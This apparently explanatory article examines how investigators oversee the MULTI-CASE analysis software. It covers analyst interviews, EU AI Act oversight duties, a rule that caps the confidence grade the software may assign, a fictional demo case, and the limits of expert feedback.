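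Letting the software learn from officers' corrections creates a similar conflict. Experienced investigators can adapt it to a particular gang, but an officer's prejudice can also become part of the software and affect other people's cases. The 2022 guidelines therefore call for anti-discrimination training first, and for regular reviews of what the system has learned. They also recommend recording who taught it what, in a way that protects officers' identities, because managers could otherwise use the record to watch their staff.

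Two of the proposals deal directly with steering and verification. Before an analyst accepts a retrained model, the software should show which messages the model would now classify differently. A detective who had marked some football messages as irrelevant might then see that a message about match tickets and an envelope would disappear. The software should also record abandoned lines of inquiry, because a court needs to know whether the police examined other explanations, and a list of only the steps that led to the suspect wouldn't show this.

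Fischer and colleagues also describe how officers sometimes follow a system's result even though they disagree with it, because doing so makes them easier to defend if something goes wrong. An option to override the software changes little for these officers unless their superiors will support them for using it.

The team did not test the guidelines on users or intend them as fixed rules. Their claim that interactive tools help prevent "blind obedience" to machines is a design argument. In the experiments on over-reliance, people still accepted wrong answers that they were free to reject.

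### What analysts told researchers

Hepenstal and colleagues started from the analysts' work instead of the software. They asked each analyst to describe one memorable task from start to finish, then drew a diagram of the decisions involved and let the analyst check it. They interviewed seven people at Britain's Ministry of Defence but left out one whose job was too different. A single researcher sorted the answers into themes, so another researcher might have grouped them differently.

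The interviews suggest two requirements besides the warning that analysts lose expertise if software does their reading. The first is that a system must allow for evidence nobody has collected. Analysts often noticed a gap and looked for material to fill it, whereas software may treat the files it holds as complete. If the seized phones in the bribery case contain no messages between the officer and the developer from March, the software should report that it found none and show which phones and dates it searched, so the detective can consider whether there is another phone.

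The second is that the system must show its reasoning so that analysts can challenge it. The analysts routinely defended their hypotheses to colleagues, who checked whether anything was missing. To test a system's reasoning in the same way, they would need to see which lines of inquiry it had followed and what arguments it had used. Hepenstal and colleagues suggest that AI could also play the colleague's role by looking for contradictions. These proposals are based on six people's accounts, and no analyst in the study used a system that implemented them.

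### What do the law and professional standards require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
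- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt.

An inspector can check whether a system has a working stop button much more easily than whether a detective is aware of the risk of over-relying on it. Even a detective who knows the risk well can accept a wrong merge at the end of a long shift. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A police force's caseload is part of that context.

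Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum work, which includes some of the settings where a wrong match does the most harm.

The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, under the law's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, most of the technical standards for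 high-risk systems are still unfinished. These standards could help designers show that oversight is effective, as the law will require.

Whether a police tool counts as high-risk depends on its purpose, and the Act does not cover systems used only for national security. Intelligence agencies have professional standards instead. In the United States, the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. These duties apply to the report regardless of who or what drafted it. An analyst who let an agent turn a B4 rumour into a plain statement of fact would breach at least the duties on source quality and uncertainty.

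### How MULTI-CASE works

MULTI-CASE gives the analyst several linked views of the same evidence: a search page, a document viewer that colours names, places and dates, a timeline, and a graph of how people, places and events are connected. The analyst can go from a person in the graph to the passage that mentions them, or play the recording. A typical investigation can produce 30,000 items and 100,000 links, far too many to read at once, so the analyst can limit the display to what lies within three or four steps of one item.

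The search can also use a list of related concepts to find more than exact matches. A search for "accommodation" finds "hut" and "hotel", and analysts can add their own terms. In the bribery case, the detective could record that "the dentist" means the officer's boss, and later searches would use that entry. This is direct steering because the detective can see the entry and remove it if it is wrong.

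All the views share one database. When someone imports a recording, one program separates the speakers, another transcribes their speech, and a third picks out names and places and adds them to the graph. The database can store each link's source document and the program that created it, so the detective can trace a mistaken connection to a bad transcript or to faulty name recognition.

#### Correcting an early step

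If an analyst finds that a transcript includes voices from a background radio, they can deselect those speakers. MULTI-CASE then rebuilds the audio without them, transcribes it again and extracts the names again. It hides the old results instead of deleting them. When an analyst corrects a transcript, the graph therefore no longer contains names from the old one.

The analyst may also have graded or commented on some of the old links. The system should probably keep a grade only where the passage behind it is unchanged, and ask the analyst about the rest.

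#### A record nobody can alter

The system saves every change to the graph in an archive that users can read but not edit, and it also logs what users do. If a detective hides the message in which the officer refuses the money, the archive still shows that the message was there and that someone hid it. The defence could learn a lot from this record if the police disclose it.

However, the archive also keeps details of people who should never have been in the case. If the detective removes the man who merely shares the developer's surname, a permanent log may still connect him with a bribery investigation years later. The force could keep the log's entries permanent but store personal details separately, so that it can delete them when the law requires. Deleting them would preserve the sequence of actions but make part of the analysis impossible to reproduce.

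#### A limit on the software's confidence

Analysts can grade links in the graph with the letters from the six-by-six version of intelligence grading. A link starts at F, for unknown. Software can raise it as far as C, "fairly reliable", but only a person can raise it to A or B, after reviewing it. Analysts can filter the graph by grade, for instance to show only the links that someone has checked.

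This is the most distinctive rule in MULTI-CASE, and it is stricter than a warning because it holds even when the software's confidence is too high. It also lets colleagues who join the case later see which links have been checked.

But the rule depends on how well the detective reviews the links. Suppose the software proposes 300 links, 30 of them wrong. If the detective catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct links, as in the earlier example, 243 correct links and 15 wrong ones are confirmed. The share of wrong links has fallen from 10% to about 6%, but colleagues will now see those 15 graded as checked by a person. It would help to note how the detective checked each link, since listening to the recording is much better evidence than glancing at a summary.

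Using these letters for links could also confuse people, because the letters normally grade the source. An analyst may read C as a comment on an informant when it is a limit on what the software may claim. A separate label such as "not yet reviewed" would be clearer.

The limit does not help with links that the software never proposes. On a test set of German news, MULTI-CASE's name recognition found 88% of the mentions of people but only 40% of the mentions of events. It did worse on text written to resemble a real case. If a meeting never enters the graph, the detective sees no grade for it and so gets no warning.

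### One lead through an invented case

Fischer and colleagues demonstrate the system with a fictional journalist, Alisa, who is looking for evidence of war crimes. She begins with recorded phone calls that are hard to follow because several people are talking. The software identifies four speakers, and she realises that two of them are radio presenters. She deselects them, and the system produces cleaner transcripts.

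Alisa then searches by concept and finds a conversation about a village where "things happened". The speakers don't mention it again, but the graph connects the village with two people, A and B, and with a second document, which places it near a larger town. She narrows the timeline to the weeks when invading troops held the area. The graph now shows a weak link between A and a longer name, because the two names appear close together in another transcript.

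Alisa's assistant reads that transcript, decides that the two names probably belong to the same man, and raises the link to B. The longer name also appears in the caption of a picture from Telegram. Image analysis finds the same face in other pictures and two videos, one of which shows a war crime. Alisa prints a report that traces her steps and includes the sources, for lawyers and investigators at the International Criminal Court to verify.

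The lead depends on four inferences: the conversation concerns a crime in that village, A was involved, A is the man with the longer name, and he is the man in the video. If each independently had an 85% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be only 52%. A conclusion that depends on four links graded B should therefore be graded lower than B, but a reader who sees four Bs could easily assume the conclusion deserves one too.

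The assistant's decision about the names matters most. If that decision is wrong, the report connects a genuine video with the wrong man. The EU's two-person rule would not cover it, because the assistant matched names in a transcript, not faces. A system could still require a second opinion whenever only one link connects a named person with a crime.

Alisa also finds a shocking image of B, recognises that it is fake and marks it as disproved. The system then archives it. This shows how an analyst could reject false evidence, but not how often analysts would recognise it. Fischer and colleagues wrote the story to demonstrate the system's functions, so Alisa notices each problem at the right moment. A real journalist might mistake the radio presenters for witnesses, or deselect a quiet voice that belonged to a witness.

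### What did eleven experts say?

Fischer and colleagues also showed the prototype to eleven experts in one three-hour session. After a one-hour presentation, the experts took turns at one workstation for five to 20 minutes each. The others watched and commented, and two researchers were there to help.

Only two of the eleven had careers as investigators. One led organised crime investigations for a federal police force, and the other was a retired commander of police special forces. The remaining nine were three researchers in speech recognition and digital forensics, three employees of a security company, a criminologist, an ethics adviser and an official who supervises security research.

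They liked the system, especially how it combined text, audio and video. The retired commander said nothing like it existed. He thought the document viewer and audio tools mattered more than the graph for confirming a theory, and would be more useful in daily work. The ethics adviser wanted to know why the software had recognised a particular speaker. Several people said users would need training.

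The experts disagreed about which errors matter more. The commander considered false matches the smaller problem because people can check them, whereas a missed lead is lost. The ethics adviser pointed out that innocent people would consider false matches worse, although a miss could also be very serious if it left others in extreme danger. One researcher stressed that a false match can draw innocent people into an investigation. The research official thought it was more important for software to find many relevant things as a start than to find everything.

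Fischer and colleagues propose a compromise that both investigators and the ethics adviser favoured. A tool should avoid misses when a person will review its results, and avoid false matches when it acts by itself. The principle is sound but hard to apply. In MULTI-CASE, the results of a search tuned to avoid misses can pass straight into name recognition and then into the graph, so the designer has to identify where the last human check happens.

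The experts also tended to accept results that seemed plausible, much as they would accept a colleague's findings, but were unforgiving of unexpected ones. A detective who believes the officer is guilty would be surprised by the message refusing the money. If this habit carries over to real cases, analysts will be most suspicious of evidence that contradicts their theory, which is the evidence they most need to consider.

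### Why approval can't show that the controls work

The session can't show why the experts praised MULTI-CASE. It may help people find and correct errors, but the experts may also have been impressed by a polished demonstration, used to poor tools, or reassured by having controls, even ones that achieve little. Nobody did the same work with another system, and the researchers did not plant errors to see who would find them. The experts also heard each other's opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement across eleven separate interviews would be.

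The designers also assessed MULTI-CASE against the 2022 ethics guidelines and admitted that it did little to detect biased behaviour by its users. This review is limited evidence, because several of the designers had written those guidelines and because a checklist can confirm that a feature exists but not that an analyst would use it at the right moment.

The National Crime Agency study by Woodhams and colleagues came closer to a field test because it used real crime data, but it also had no comparison tool and no planted errors.

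To test MULTI-CASE fairly, researchers could give two groups of detectives the same invented case, containing, say, ten false links and ten true ones. One group would use the full system, and the other would use a version that lets software award any grade. The researchers would then count how many false links reached each group's final reports and how many true ones the detectives threw out. If limiting the grades software can award works, the group with the full system should report fewer false links without a similar loss of true ones.

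The researchers could separately test how well detectives can correct early steps. They would ask each detective to remove a radio presenter from a recording, then count how many of the places the presenter mentioned were still in the graph and check whether any of the suspects' words had disappeared. That would measure effective control directly, whether or not the detective enjoyed using the system.
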